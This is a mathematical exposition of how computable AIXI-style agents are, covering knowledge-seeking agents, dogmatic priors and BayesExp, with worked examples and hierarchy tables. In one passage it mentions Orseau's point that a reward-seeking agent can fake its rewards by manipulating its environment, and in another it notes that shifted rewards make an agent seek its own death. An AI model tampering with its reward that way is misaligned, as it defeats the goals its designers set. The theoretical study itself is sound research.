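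The margin has to shrink from one step to the next. Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same accuracy at every step, which allows small losses to add up. Suppose action β gives a reward of 0.98 at every step from then on, while α gives nothing and leaves the same choice for the next step. Each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, so waiting one step lowers the best attainable value only from 0.98 to about 0.97. With ε = 0.1, their formula rounds both values to 0.95. If the tie rule favours α, the policy selects it at every step and earns nothing. A margin of ε/4 at the first step, ε/8 at the second and so on keeps the total loss below ε. These margins are computable, so the policy is still limit computable and the theorem still holds.

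AIMU is easier to compute than AIXI because its environment is a computable measure. If the discount function is also computable, the agent can approximate any value to a given accuracy by ignoring distant steps. For example, if each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before, everything after the next 51 steps contributes less than 0.005 to the value. An ε-optimal AIMU is therefore computable, although with two actions and two percepts the tree of futures for 51 steps has about 5 × 10³⁰ branches. An exactly optimal policy is Δ⁰₂, because approximating the values of two actions can't confirm that they are exactly equal.

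The journal version gives these levels:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| AINU | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |
| AIXI | Δ⁰₃, Σ⁰₁-hard | Δ⁰₂, Σ⁰₁-hard |

A policy is Σ⁰₁-hard if an algorithm can translate every Σ⁰₁ question, such as whether a program halts, into a question about which action the policy takes. Π⁰₂-hard means the same for Π⁰₂ questions. The Δ entries are upper bounds that hold for every environment or universal machine of the relevant kind. The hardness entries hold for specific environments in the case of AINU and for a specific universal machine in the case of AIXI.

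### Why AIXI is not computable on any machine

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is incomputable for every universal machine by adapting Putnam's diagonal argument to agents. Suppose that a computable policy were optimal under ξ. Then one could build a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows this policy, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. Because this environment is computable, ξ includes it with some weight w > 0.

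An agent that follows the policy in this environment never departs from it, so it earns nothing. Hutter proved earlier that an agent using ξ learns to predict the value of its own policy, so the value that ξ assigns to the policy tends to 0. But the environment gave every percept so far a probability of 1, so its weight is still at least w. Any other action in this environment leads to a reward of 1 forever, so departing from the policy has a value of at least w under ξ. Once the policy's value under ξ falls below w, another action is better, so the policy is not optimal.

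The argument also limits computable approximations. If a computable policy is ε-optimal, the weight w of its adversarial environment is at most ε. This weight is also at least 2^(−K), up to a constant factor, where K is the complexity of the policy. The policy's description must therefore be at least log₂(1/ε) bits long, up to an additive constant. This limit is weak for a fixed ε, since even one millionth requires only about 20 bits. But it rules out any computable policy whose shortfall under ξ tends to zero on every history.

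### A mixture that encodes the halting problem

For a specially chosen machine, Leike and Hutter show that even a fairly rough approximation to AIXI solves the halting problem. They construct an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the observations consist of n ones followed by a zero. The next action then determines everything that follows:

- After α, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every step.
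- After β, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step if program n halts. If program n never halts, the environment ends.

This environment is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can start with a probability of 0 for the rewards after β and raise it if program n halts.

The new mixture is ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ. By a lemma, this is also a universal mixture because it contains a positive share of ξ. Before the agent chooses an action, ν and ξ give the percepts the same probability, so their relative weights remain 4/5 and 1/5. What ξ predicts after either action is unknown, but ξ can contribute at most 1/5.

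| | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | at most 4/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 = 3/5 | at least 4/5 |
| Program n never halts | at least 4/5 · 1/2 = 2/5 | at most 1/5 |

The wrong action lowers the value by at least 1/5 in both cases. Leike and Hutter do not rescale the weights to add up to 1, so they obtain a gap of 1/8, and they set ε = 1/9. Every policy that stays within 1/9 of the optimum takes β exactly when program n halts, so one could determine whether any program halts from the policy's actions.

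### A value that counts only endless futures

Hutter originally defined AIXI with a different value function, which Leike and Hutter call *iterative*, in contrast to the *recursive* value used so far. The iterative value is

W(h) = (1/Γ_t) · lim Σ ν(e_t … e_m | h) · (γ(t) r_t + … + γ(m) r_m), as m → ∞,

where the sum runs over all percept sequences up to step m. It adapts a standard search method for games, which looks ahead to a fixed depth and evaluates complete sequences of moves.

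The recursive value multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching it. The iterative value multiplies each reward by the probability of the whole sequence up to time step m, in the limit as m goes to infinity, so it does not count rewards received before the environment ends if it ever does. The two values agree for AIMU, because its environment never ends.

The iterative value can lead an agent to make bad choices when its environment may end. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action β gives a small reward ε and the environment continues forever without further rewards. The iterative value of α is 0, so the agent takes β. If ε is 0.01, it gives up 99 per cent of the available reward. Leike and Hutter conclude that the iterative agent does not maximise expected reward.

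The iterative value is also harder to compute. A longer horizon adds rewards but removes futures that end, so the total can fall as well as rise. With a halting oracle, an algorithm can approach the optimal iterative value from above, but it cannot determine how close it is. The upper limits for AINU and AIXI are one level higher than before, while those for AIMU stay the same:

| Agent | Optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
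|---|---|---|
| Iterative AIMU | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₁ (computable) |
| Iterative AINU | Δ⁰₄, Σ⁰₃-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |
| Iterative AIXI | Δ⁰₄, Π⁰₂-hard | Δ⁰₃, Π⁰₂-hard |

Leike and Hutter prove that ε-optimal iterative AIXI can be Π⁰₂-hard by changing what happens after β in the halting construction. The environment checks whether program n halts on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. It gives a reward of 1 each time a run halts, and it ends at the first input on which the program runs forever. The iterative value of β in this environment is 1 if program n halts on every input and 0 otherwise. A policy within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore determine whether program n halts on every input, which no limit computation can do for all programs.

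The recursive value avoids this difficulty because it still includes early rewards. If program n halts on the first thousand inputs and then fails, β gives a reward of 1 for a thousand steps. If the weights are multiplied by 0.9 at each step, the recursive value of β is almost exactly 1, whatever happens on later inputs. M and the measure mixture M̄ differ in the same way.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) also considers agents with a fixed lifetime, which ignore all rewards after some step m. Under both definitions, these agents have optimal policies in Δ⁰₃ and ε-optimal policies in Δ⁰₂. The extra level comes from having to know whether a future continues forever, which does not matter to an agent with a fixed lifetime.

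### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

Leike and Hutter prefer the recursive value partly because it is easier to compute, and they leave open whether an environment can really end. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, since an agent that receives no percept can take no further action. They prove that, under the recursive value, this death is equivalent to entering a state where every reward is 0 and which the agent can never leave.

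Assigning zero reward to death is an implicit assumption with large effects. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, so an agent that knows the environment avoids certain death whenever another action has a positive value. Subtracting a constant that makes all rewards negative makes death the best outcome, and the agent seeks it. In an environment that never ends, the same subtraction would not change the agent's preferences.

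The proof that the numerator of V\* is lower semicomputable requires that rewards are never negative. With negative rewards, a larger probability can lower the total, so rising bounds on probabilities no longer give rising bounds on value. The value is still limit computable because an algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate the contribution of the first m steps to any accuracy, and the discount function limits how much the remaining steps can add or subtract.

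Martin and colleagues also found that AIXI becomes more confident of its safety the longer it survives. Suppose that one environment ends with probability 0.1 at each step, and another never ends but otherwise gives the same relative probabilities. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the weight of the risky environment, relative to the safe one, by 0.9, so after 50 steps the ratio is about 1/200 of what it was. AIXI can never receive evidence for the risky environment over the safe one, because it would have to observe its own death. As it survives longer, the probability it assigns to dying from its next action tends to zero. It may still expect to die if it did something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff.

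The missing probability may instead reflect a hypothesis that fails to make a prediction. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) propose this reading in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the semimeasure as a set of probability measures, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations. The agent is completely ignorant about which measure is right. They evaluate a policy with the *Choquet integral*, a generalisation of expected value that, for these semimeasures, equals the lowest expected value under any measure in the set.

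If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation gives reward 0 at every further step. The Choquet integral then equals the recursive value exactly, so the death and ignorance interpretations lead to the same choices. The choices can differ if 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives reward 1. Action 2 gives reward 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

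| Policy | Value if missing probability means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always take action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

If missing probability is interpreted as ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, because 1 is the lowest possible reward. The risky action is then better, while an agent that equates missing probability with death prefers the safe one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a real chance of death. They also acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

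The results extend to agents that maximise a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each infinite history and need not be a sum of rewards. The function must be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines the history's utility to any given accuracy. Otherwise there may be no optimal policy. For instance, suppose an agent does not discount and receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking some action at step t. Whenever it takes the action, it would have received more by waiting one more step.

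The optimal value at the start of the interaction is lower semicomputable under the Choquet integral if the utility function is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter's theorem places the optimal value at a higher level, Δ⁰₂, but it covers the value after any history, and computing that value requires dividing by the history's probability. Wyeth and Hutter note that their result does not directly improve the result on ε-optimal AIXI, which needs only a limit-computable value.

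### What is proved about exact AIXI

Leike and Hutter claim in the abstract of the journal version that "AIXI is not limit computable, thus it cannot be approximated using finite computation". They made the same claim in the 2015 abstract, where AIXI meant the iterative agent. They proved the claim for that agent with one universal mixture, since even the ε-optimal policies are Π⁰₂-hard. In the journal version they changed the definition to use the recursive value but kept the sentence. Their theorems about recursive AIXI show only that it is incomputable on every machine and Σ⁰₁-hard on one. The halting problem is also incomputable and Σ⁰₁-hard, yet it is limit computable, so these theorems don't rule out a limit-computable AIXI.

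The closest theorem is about AINU. It uses an environment in which coin flips produce n ones followed by a zero, and the agent then chooses between actions α and β. Action β gives a reward of 1 at every later step. Action α gives the same rewards with a probability that depends on program n. Input 0 adds 1/2 to this probability if the program halts on it, input 1 adds 1/4, and so on. The two actions are equally good exactly when program n halts on every input, so an agent that breaks ties in favor of α chooses α in exactly those cases. Whether a program halts on every input is a Π⁰₂ question that is not limit computable, so this agent's policy is not limit computable either.

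This proof depends on how the agent breaks ties. Action β is never worse than α, so an agent that always takes β is also optimal, and its policy is trivially computable. The tie rule here determines whether the agent's policy is trivially computable or not even limit computable, although Leike and Hutter say that tie-breaking is irrelevant and can be arbitrary.

A different environment removes the dependence on ties. The argument is not in either paper, but it uses only their methods. Coin flips again produce n ones and a zero. After α, the agent then receives a reward of 1 at every step with probability p, and otherwise the environment ends. After β, the same happens with probability q. Both probabilities start at 0, and an algorithm raises them while it runs program n, which it treats as a program that produces guesses about which action to take at this point. Whenever the guess changes,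 the algorithm raises the probability for the other action until that action leads by 1/4, then by 1/8, then by 1/16 and so on:

| Guess of program n | p (reward after α) | q (reward after β) |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0 | 1/4 |
| changes to β | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| changes back to α | 3/8 | 7/16 |

The probabilities never exceed 1/2, and because they only rise, the environment is lower semicomputable. If the guesses settle on one action, the other action is better. Every limit-computable policy is the limit of some program's guesses, so no such policy is optimal in this environment, however it breaks ties. An ε-optimal policy avoids this problem because one action's lead over the other falls below ε after enough changes.

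Extending this from AINU to AIXI requires mixing the new environment with ξ, under which the values of α and β might differ by enough to outweigh a small lead. This difference can be removed by averaging ξ with a copy that exchanges α and β only at the step directly after the first observed zero. In an equal mixture of the two, both actions at that step lead to exactly the same probabilities. The full mixture gives ξ and the copy a weight of 1/4 each and the new environment a weight of 1/2. It contains a positive share of ξ, so it is a universal mixture, and only the new environment can make one action better than the other at that step. The new environment's rewards do not depend on later actions, so they do not interfere with the agent's plans for the rest of the mixture. No limit-computable policy is optimal for this mixture, so the claim about exact recursive AIXI is true for at least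 one choice of ξ.

AIXI may be limit computable for some universal mixtures. If a mixture produced ties after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right action for each of these and output the action that currently looks better after every other history. This would make AIXI limit computable for that mixture. Leike and Hutter leave open whether ties occur infinitely often or only finitely often for some universal mixture, but they ask this only about iterative AIXI.

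The recursive agent has a limit-computable ε-optimal version for every universal mixture and every ε > 0, so the second half of the quoted sentence, that finite computation cannot approximate AIXI, is too strong for this agent. Leike and Hutter add that ε can shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the value of the limit-computable policy under ξ converges to the optimal value.

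## How computable knowledge-seeking agents are

A reward-seeking agent learns the results of only the actions it takes. Suppose an agent knows that lever α always gives a reward of 0.6. It believes that lever β gives 1 at every step with probability 0.1, and nothing with probability 0.9. Rewards at successive steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Trying β once and then keeping to the better lever has an expected value of 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 1/2 · 0.6 = 0.37. Always pulling α has a value of 0.6, so the agent pulls α. This teaches it nothing about β, so it makes the same choice at every later step. Even if β always gives 1, the agent receives 0.6 forever, and its predictions of its own rewards are always right.

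An agent using ξ learns to predict the value of its own policy, but Leike points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that the agent may never find out that another policy is better.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent that seeks knowledge instead of reward. He describes it as halfway between Solomonoff induction and AIXI. It chooses actions, as AIXI does, but its only goal is to explore its world. In the 2014 journal version, he objects that AIXI is not fully autonomous because it needs a "teacher" to define its tasks through rewards.

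Orseau gave two more reasons in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). A reward-seeking agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment, but a knowledge-seeking agent would learn nothing by doing this, because it already knows whatever it would put there. A reward-seeking agent must also divide its time between using what it knows and looking for something better. A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't face this conflict, because exploring is its goal.

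### Entropy and information

There are two main versions of the agent. Both look ahead to some last step m. Let h be the history so far, e a possible sequence of percepts from now until step m, and ξ(e | h) the probability that the mixture gives to e if the agent follows a certain plan. For now, assume that no environment can end. The *entropy-seeking agent* chooses the plan with the highest value of

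V_Ent(h) = Σ −ξ(e | h) · log₂ ξ(e | h),

where the sum runs over all possible sequences e. The quantity −log₂ ξ(e | h) is the logarithmic loss of ξ if e occurs. The agent therefore chooses the plan under which it expects its own predictions to do worst.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013), introduced the *information-seeking agent*. It maximises

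V_IG(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h) · log₂ (ν(e | h) / ξ(e | h)),

where the sum runs over all environments ν and all sequences e, and w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after the history h. The logarithm is the number of bits by which the loss of ξ exceeds that of ν. The formula calculates the expected excess for each environment, as if that environment were the true one, and averages the results using the agent's current weights. This average also equals the expected fall in the entropy of the weights, which measures the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in.

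In the lever example, β has an information value of about 0.47 bits and α has none, so an information-seeking agent pulls β first.

The two values differ by the average entropy of the percepts within each environment:

V_Ent(h) = V_IG(h) + average noise.

The noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. If every environment in the class is deterministic, there is no noise, so the two agents are the same.

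### Noise

Suppose there are two possible environments with equal weights, and the agent can flip a coin, run a clean test or run a noisy test. The coin gives a random percept in both environments. The clean test gives 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second. The noisy test gives the opposite result a quarter of the time and otherwise matches the clean test.

| Action | Probability of a 1 in the first environment | Probability of a 1 in the second | Entropy | Noise | Information |
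|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Clean test | 0 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Noisy test | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 bit | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |

An agent that looks one step ahead and seeks entropy is indifferent between these actions, even though it learns nothing from the coin. If the first environment has a weight of 0.9 instead, the clean test yields only 0.47 bits of entropy, while each coin flip still yields one bit. The entropy-seeking agent then flips the coin forever, whatever its horizon. The information-seeking agent takes the clean test, because the test yields 0.47 bits of information and the coin yields none.

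Orseau acknowledged in the MIRI interview that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. He said it might watch static on a television forever, because it may mistake noise for information.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) tested approximations of these agents in simulated mazes. It included a third agent of Orseau's, which scores a percept by −ξ instead of −log ξ and is attracted to noise in the same way. One tile in each maze dispensed a reward with probability 0.75. In the simpler set-up, the agents knew the maze but not the location of the dispenser. Once they found it, its random rewards were the only remaining source of entropy, so the two entropy-seeking agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent had nothing left to learn and wandered at random, so it explored slightly more of the maze.

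The gap was much larger when the agents also had to learn the layout. In one run, the information-seeking agent ignored the dispenser and explored over 90 per cent of the maze by step 440. These experiments illustrate the definitions but provide little evidence about the ideal agents, because the planner searched only six steps ahead and estimated values by random sampling.

### Environments that may end

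The environments in ξ are semimeasures, so a percept may never arrive. Leike and Hutter show that this can mislead an entropy-seeking agent even when the environments are otherwise deterministic. In their example, two environments have equal weights. Action α produces a percept with probability only 0.1, but that percept is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other. Action β produces the percept 0 with probability 0.5 in both environments, so the agent learns nothing from it.

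The mixture gives each percept after α a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields 2 · 0.05 · log₂ 20, or about 0.432. For β it yields 0.5 · log₂ 2 = 0.5, which is higher, so the agent picks β.

Leike and Hutter therefore use ξ_norm, which normalises ξ as M_norm normalises M. Each of the two percepts after α then has probability 1/2, so α scores 1 bit. The percept after β is certain, so β scores 0 and the agent picks α. Counting the end of the environment as another outcome would not have helped. The scores would have been about 0.57 for α and 1 for β, because whether the environment ends is itself a kind of noise.

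Leike and Hutter also use ξ_norm in their formula for the information-seeking agent, but without normalising the individual environments. This creates a new problem, which appears if β always produces its percept:

| Formula | α | β with probability 0.5 | β with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, not normalised | 0.432 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Entropy, normalised | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Information, only the mixture normalised | −0.232 | −0.5 | 0 |
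| Information, nothing normalised | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The third row follows their printed formula. It gives the right choice in their example, but it prefers β if β's percept is certain, even though the agent still learns nothing from β. Some scores are negative because the formula compares an environment that loses probability with a mixture that does not. In the last row, α scores 0.1 because it yields one bit of information one time in ten. The information-seeking agent is therefore better defined without normalisation. The problem disappears if ξ is a measure, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* assumes. It does not affect the computability bounds, because the proof works for each version of the formula.

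### Bounds for finite horizons

Leike and Hutter prove that, for both agents, the best attainable value is limit computable (Δ⁰₂), some optimal policy is in Δ⁰₃, and for every ε > 0 some ε-optimal policy is limit computable. These are the same upper bounds as for AIXI.

For the entropy-seeking agent, the proof needs only the lemma on arithmetic. The mixture ξ is lower semicomputable, so ξ_norm is limit computable, and ξ_norm is positive for every sequence of percepts. There are only finitely many plans up to step m. For example, with two actions, two percepts and three steps left, a plan specifies an action at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points, so there are 128 plans, each with eight possible percept sequences. An algorithm can calculate the entropy of each plan from its current approximations of ξ_norm. The highest of the 128 results converges as the approximations converge.

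The information-seeking value needs an extra step because it is a sum over infinitely many environments. Leike and Hutter again cite the lemma, but it covers only finitely many operations and only logarithms of positive numbers, and some environments assign probability 0 to a percept sequence. A halting oracle handles both problems. The logarithm in V_IG splits into log₂ ν(e | h) and log₂ ξ(e | h). The second part is the same for every environment, so its sum involves only ξ. In the first part, each environment contributes its weight times a term of the form p · log₂ p, where p = ν(e | h). The absolute value of this term is at most 0.54, and it tends to 0 as p does.

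Leaving out some environments therefore changes the sum for each percept sequence by at most 0.54 times their combined weight. An algorithm with a halting oracle can calculate, to any accuracy, the combined weight of the first N environments and of all environments, and increase N until the difference is negligible. The value is computable with a halting oracle, so it is limit computable.

The bounds on policies then follow as they do for AIXI, with possible ties costing the exactly optimal policy a level.

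The bounds matter only if the last step m moves ahead as the agent acts, which Leike and Hutter allow. If m is fixed, only finitely many histories matter, and a finite table can list the best action after each. Such a policy is computable, even if no algorithm can find the table. If m moves, the best plan at one step may not be the best at the next. An optimal policy then has to mean one that makes a new plan at every step and takes that plan's first action.

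### Whether the bounds can be lowered

Leike and Hutter give only upper bounds for knowledge-seeking agents. In 2015 they listed as an open question whether the Δ⁰₃ bound can be improved, and they expected that it cannot. Their 2017 journal version has no lower bounds for these agents either, and it no longer lists the question.

Any improvement would have to place the policy in Δ⁰₂. Their journal version shows that a policy in Σ⁰₂ or Π⁰₂ is already in Δ⁰₂, because the agent takes an action exactly when it takes none of the finitely many others.

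The construction used for exact AIXI can be adapted to show that their expectation was right for at least one universal mixture, if the entropy-seeking agent looks only one step ahead. This argument is not in either paper. Suppose there are two actions, α and β, and two percepts, 0 and 1. Coin flips again produce n ones followed by a zero. At the next step, both actions produce percept 0 with probability 1/2. Percept 1 has probability p after α and q after β, and the environment ends with the remaining probability.

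The probabilities p and q rise in response to the guesses of program n as they did for AIXI, so if the guesses settle on one action, the other action ends up with the higher probability. Neither probability exceeds 1/2, so the two percepts are closer to equally likely after that other action, which gives it a higher normalised entropy.

A universal mixture can give this environment half of the total weight and divide the other half equally among ξ and three copies of ξ that, at this one step, swap the actions, the percepts or both. Together, these four add the same amount to every combination of action and percept. This makes the odds more even after both actions but does not change which action is better. As with AIXI, no limit-computable policy is therefore optimal for this mixture. The argument does not settle the question for longer horizons or for the information-seeking agent.

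### Infinite horizons

With an infinite horizon, the values may be infinite, since a coin flipped at every step adds one bit of entropy each time. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, discounting can keep the values finite, and for an information-seeking agent, so can a prior with finite entropy. The weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, so an information-seeking agent that uses them as its prior still needs discounting.

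Leike and Hutter conclude that discounting generally raises their bounds by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy, to Δ⁰₃ for the values, Δ⁰₄ for optimal policies and Δ⁰₃ for ε-optimal policies. The bounds rise because the discounted value is a limit as the horizon m grows, and the value for each m is itself only limit computable. For AIXI, the two limits merge into one because the total reward can only increase along both.

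Entropy does not have this property. The term −p · log₂ p rises until p is about 0.37 and then falls, from 0.5 at p = 1/2 to about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In a deterministic environment, the mixture's predictions approach certainty, so these terms shrink. The agent's uncertainty about its environment can also fall once one environment has more than half of the weight. Leike and Hutter therefore cannot assume that the value only rises with the horizon, and their general proof needs nested limits.

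The paper gives no formula for the discounted values, and under a natural choice the extra level is unnecessary. Suppose the expected entropy of each percept is multiplied by the discount weight of its step. With four possible percepts, each has at most 2 bits of entropy, so the steps after m add at most 2 bits times the share of the discount weight that remains after m. An algorithm with a halting oracle can choose m to make this remainder arbitrarily small and calculate the rest to any accuracy. The value is then limit computable again, and the policies have the same bounds as with a finite horizon. This also works for information if the environments are measures, because the expected information from a percept never exceeds its entropy. Because the proof limits what distant steps can contribute, it does not need the value to rise with the horizon.

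### What the agents learn

Orseau proved in 2011 that his knowledge-seeking agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a certain class of horizon functions. This means that the value of the agent's policy, measured in entropy or information rather than reward, converges to the best attainable value with probability 1. According to Leike and Hutter's summary of the results, both the entropy-seeking and the information-seeking agent have this property in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

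The result for stochastic environments covers only the information-seeking agent. Orseau and colleagues define this agent for any countable class of environments and any prior, including the class of all stochastic computable environments with a prior based on Solomonoff's. They prove that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that AIXI lacks.

The formula for V_IG shows why seeking information helps an agent predict well even for actions it never takes. The formula averages the excess loss of ξ over all environments, including the true one, and no term in this average is negative if the environments are measures. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 1/100 and no plan has an information value above 0.00001 bits. Then the expected excess loss of ξ in the true environment is at most 0.001 bits under every plan. If there are two possible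 next percepts, the inequality used to prove Solomonoff's theorem implies that the mixture's forecast is within 0.02 of the true probability, whichever action the agent takes. With probability 1, the weight of the true environment does not tend to zero, so the agent must be predicting well for every action once little information is left to gain.

Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent that only wanted to predict well might choose a trap in which every percept is the same, since its predictions there would be perfect. A knowledge-seeking agent expects to learn nothing there, so it gives the trap no value. But it can avoid only the traps it expects. If an untried action unexpectedly destroys most of what it could have explored, the agent will learn to predict only what is left.

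An information-seeking agent would soon discover that lever β gives a reward of 1, but it would then have no reason to prefer β to α, because it could learn nothing more from either lever. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp seeks information only in bursts and pursues reward the rest of the time.

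## A limit-computable agent that learns to act well

BayesExp adds exploration to AIXI, because AIXI alone may settle for poor rewards forever. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts the conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. Orseau refuted it in 2010 and published a journal version in 2013. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) then showed how badly AIXI can do with an unlucky choice of universal machine.

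### How a prior can stop AIXI from exploring

Their main example is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy π, such as always pulling the same lever. Let ν be an environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. The new universal mixture is

ξ′ = ½ν + 0.005ξ.

Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.99 for ν and 0.01 for ξ.

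Suppose the agent has followed π so far. Both components have assigned the same probability to every percept, so their relative weights have not changed. If the agent departs from π, it gets no further reward under ν, and ξ can contribute at most its own weight, so departing has a value below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following π has the same value as under ξ. The agent therefore keeps following π as long as that value is above 0.01. This threshold can be brought arbitrarily close to 0 by giving ξ a smaller weight.

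For example, suppose the agent predicts bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and π guesses right every third time. With this prior, AIXI also averages only 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2.

The same change of prior would hardly affect a sequence predictor. The change divides the weight of each hypothesis by at most 200, which adds fewer than 8 bits to the predictor's total loss. A predictor sees the data that refute a bad hypothesis no matter what it forecasts, but AIXI would have to depart from π to see the data that refute ν.

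A Bayesian agent can also stop exploring under a prior that nobody designed to mislead it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, describe an agent with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, …. Each step's reward has 0.9 times the weight of the previous step's.

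At step 0, trying the second action once and then keeping to the better action has a value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying the second. But if the agent first tries it at step 100 and receives no reward, the probability that the action will never yield a reward rises to 102/103. Any later attempt is worth at most 102/103 · 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, so the agent never tries the action again, even if it starts yielding rewards at step 200.

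### Weak asymptotic optimality and the effective horizon

Let V\*(h) be the best value that any policy can attain in the true environment after a history h, and V^π(h) the value that the agent's own policy π attains there. The agent is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

(1/t) · Σ (V\*(h_k) − V^π(h_k)) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1,

where the sum runs over the steps k = 1, …, t and h_k is the agent's history before step k. *Strong* asymptotic optimality requires the shortfall itself to tend to zero, not just its average. Suppose an agent's shortfall is 1/2 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and zero at all others. After a million steps it has had 1,000 bad ones, so the average is 0.0005. This agent is weakly but not strongly optimal.

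To find out whether an unfamiliar course of action pays, an agent may have to pursue it for a long time. The discount function determines how long is enough. With Γ_t as the total weight of all steps from t onwards, the *effective horizon* is

H_t(ε) = the smallest H such that Γ_{t+H}/Γ_t ≤ ε.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that two policies differ in value by at most ε if they take the same actions for the next H_t(ε) steps. If each step has 0.99 times the weight of the one before, H_t(0.01) is 459 steps at every time t.

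Some other discount functions make the agent more farsighted as it gets older. If step t has weight 1/t², then Γ_t is about 1/t and the horizon for ε = 0.1 is about 9t, nine times the agent's age. By the time the agent had explored for one full horizon, that exploration would have taken up 90 per cent of all its steps, so exploration could never become rare. Leike and Hutter cite Lattimore's theorem that weak asymptotic optimality is possible only if the horizon grows more slowly than t. Geometric discounting meets this condition, but power discounting, such as 1/t², does not.

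### How BayesExp works

Lattimore introduced BayesExp in his 2013 thesis. The agent uses a sequence of thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that falls towards zero. At step t, it does the following:

1. It calculates the effective horizon H_t(ε_t).
2. It calculates the most information, in expected bits, that any plan would yield about the environment within that horizon.
3. If this is more than ε_t, it follows the best information-seeking plan for H_t(ε_t) steps.
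4. Otherwise, it takes one step of the reward-seeking policy that is optimal under ξ.
5. It returns to the first instruction.

The pseudocode in the journal version has the agent explore for "m steps", where m = t + H_t(ε_t). But m is the number of the last exploration step, and both the text of that paper and the 2015 version give the length as H_t(ε_t) steps. Under the pseudocode, each exploration would more than double the number of steps the agent has taken. For example, with a horizon of 459 steps at t = 10,000, the agent would explore for 10,459 steps instead of 459.

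BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies for reward and for information, so Leike and Hutter can show only that it is Δ⁰₃. They expect it is not limit computable but have no proof.

### The limit-computable version

Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent by replacing both optimal policies with nearly optimal ones. Their theorem requires a computable, nonincreasing sequence of positive thresholds with ε_t → 0 and

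H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

If such a sequence exists, then some limit-computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments.

For geometric discounting at 0.99, the thresholds ε_t = 1/√t meet the condition:

| t | ε_t | H_t(ε_t) | H_t(ε_t)/(t · ε_t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.01 | 459 | 4.6 |
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 688 | 0.69 |
| 10⁸ | 0.0001 | 917 | 0.09 |

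The ratio is about 50 · ln t/√t, which tends to zero. Thresholds of ε_t = 1/t would fall too fast, because the ratio would then equal the horizon, which grows without limit.

The proof follows Lattimore's proof for BayesExp, which has three parts. The first shows that the agent acts well when it seeks reward. At those steps, no plan would yield more than ε_t bits of information within the horizon. As with the information-seeking agent, ξ must then predict the results of every plan almost correctly once ε_t is small enough. So each plan has nearly the same value under ξ as in the true environment, and the best plan under ξ is nearly the best in the true environment.

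For example, if the true environment has a weight of 1/100 and ε_t is one millionth, the probability ξ assigns to any event within the horizon is within 0.006 of the true probability. The value of the reward-seeking policy is then at most about 0.012 below the best attainable value.

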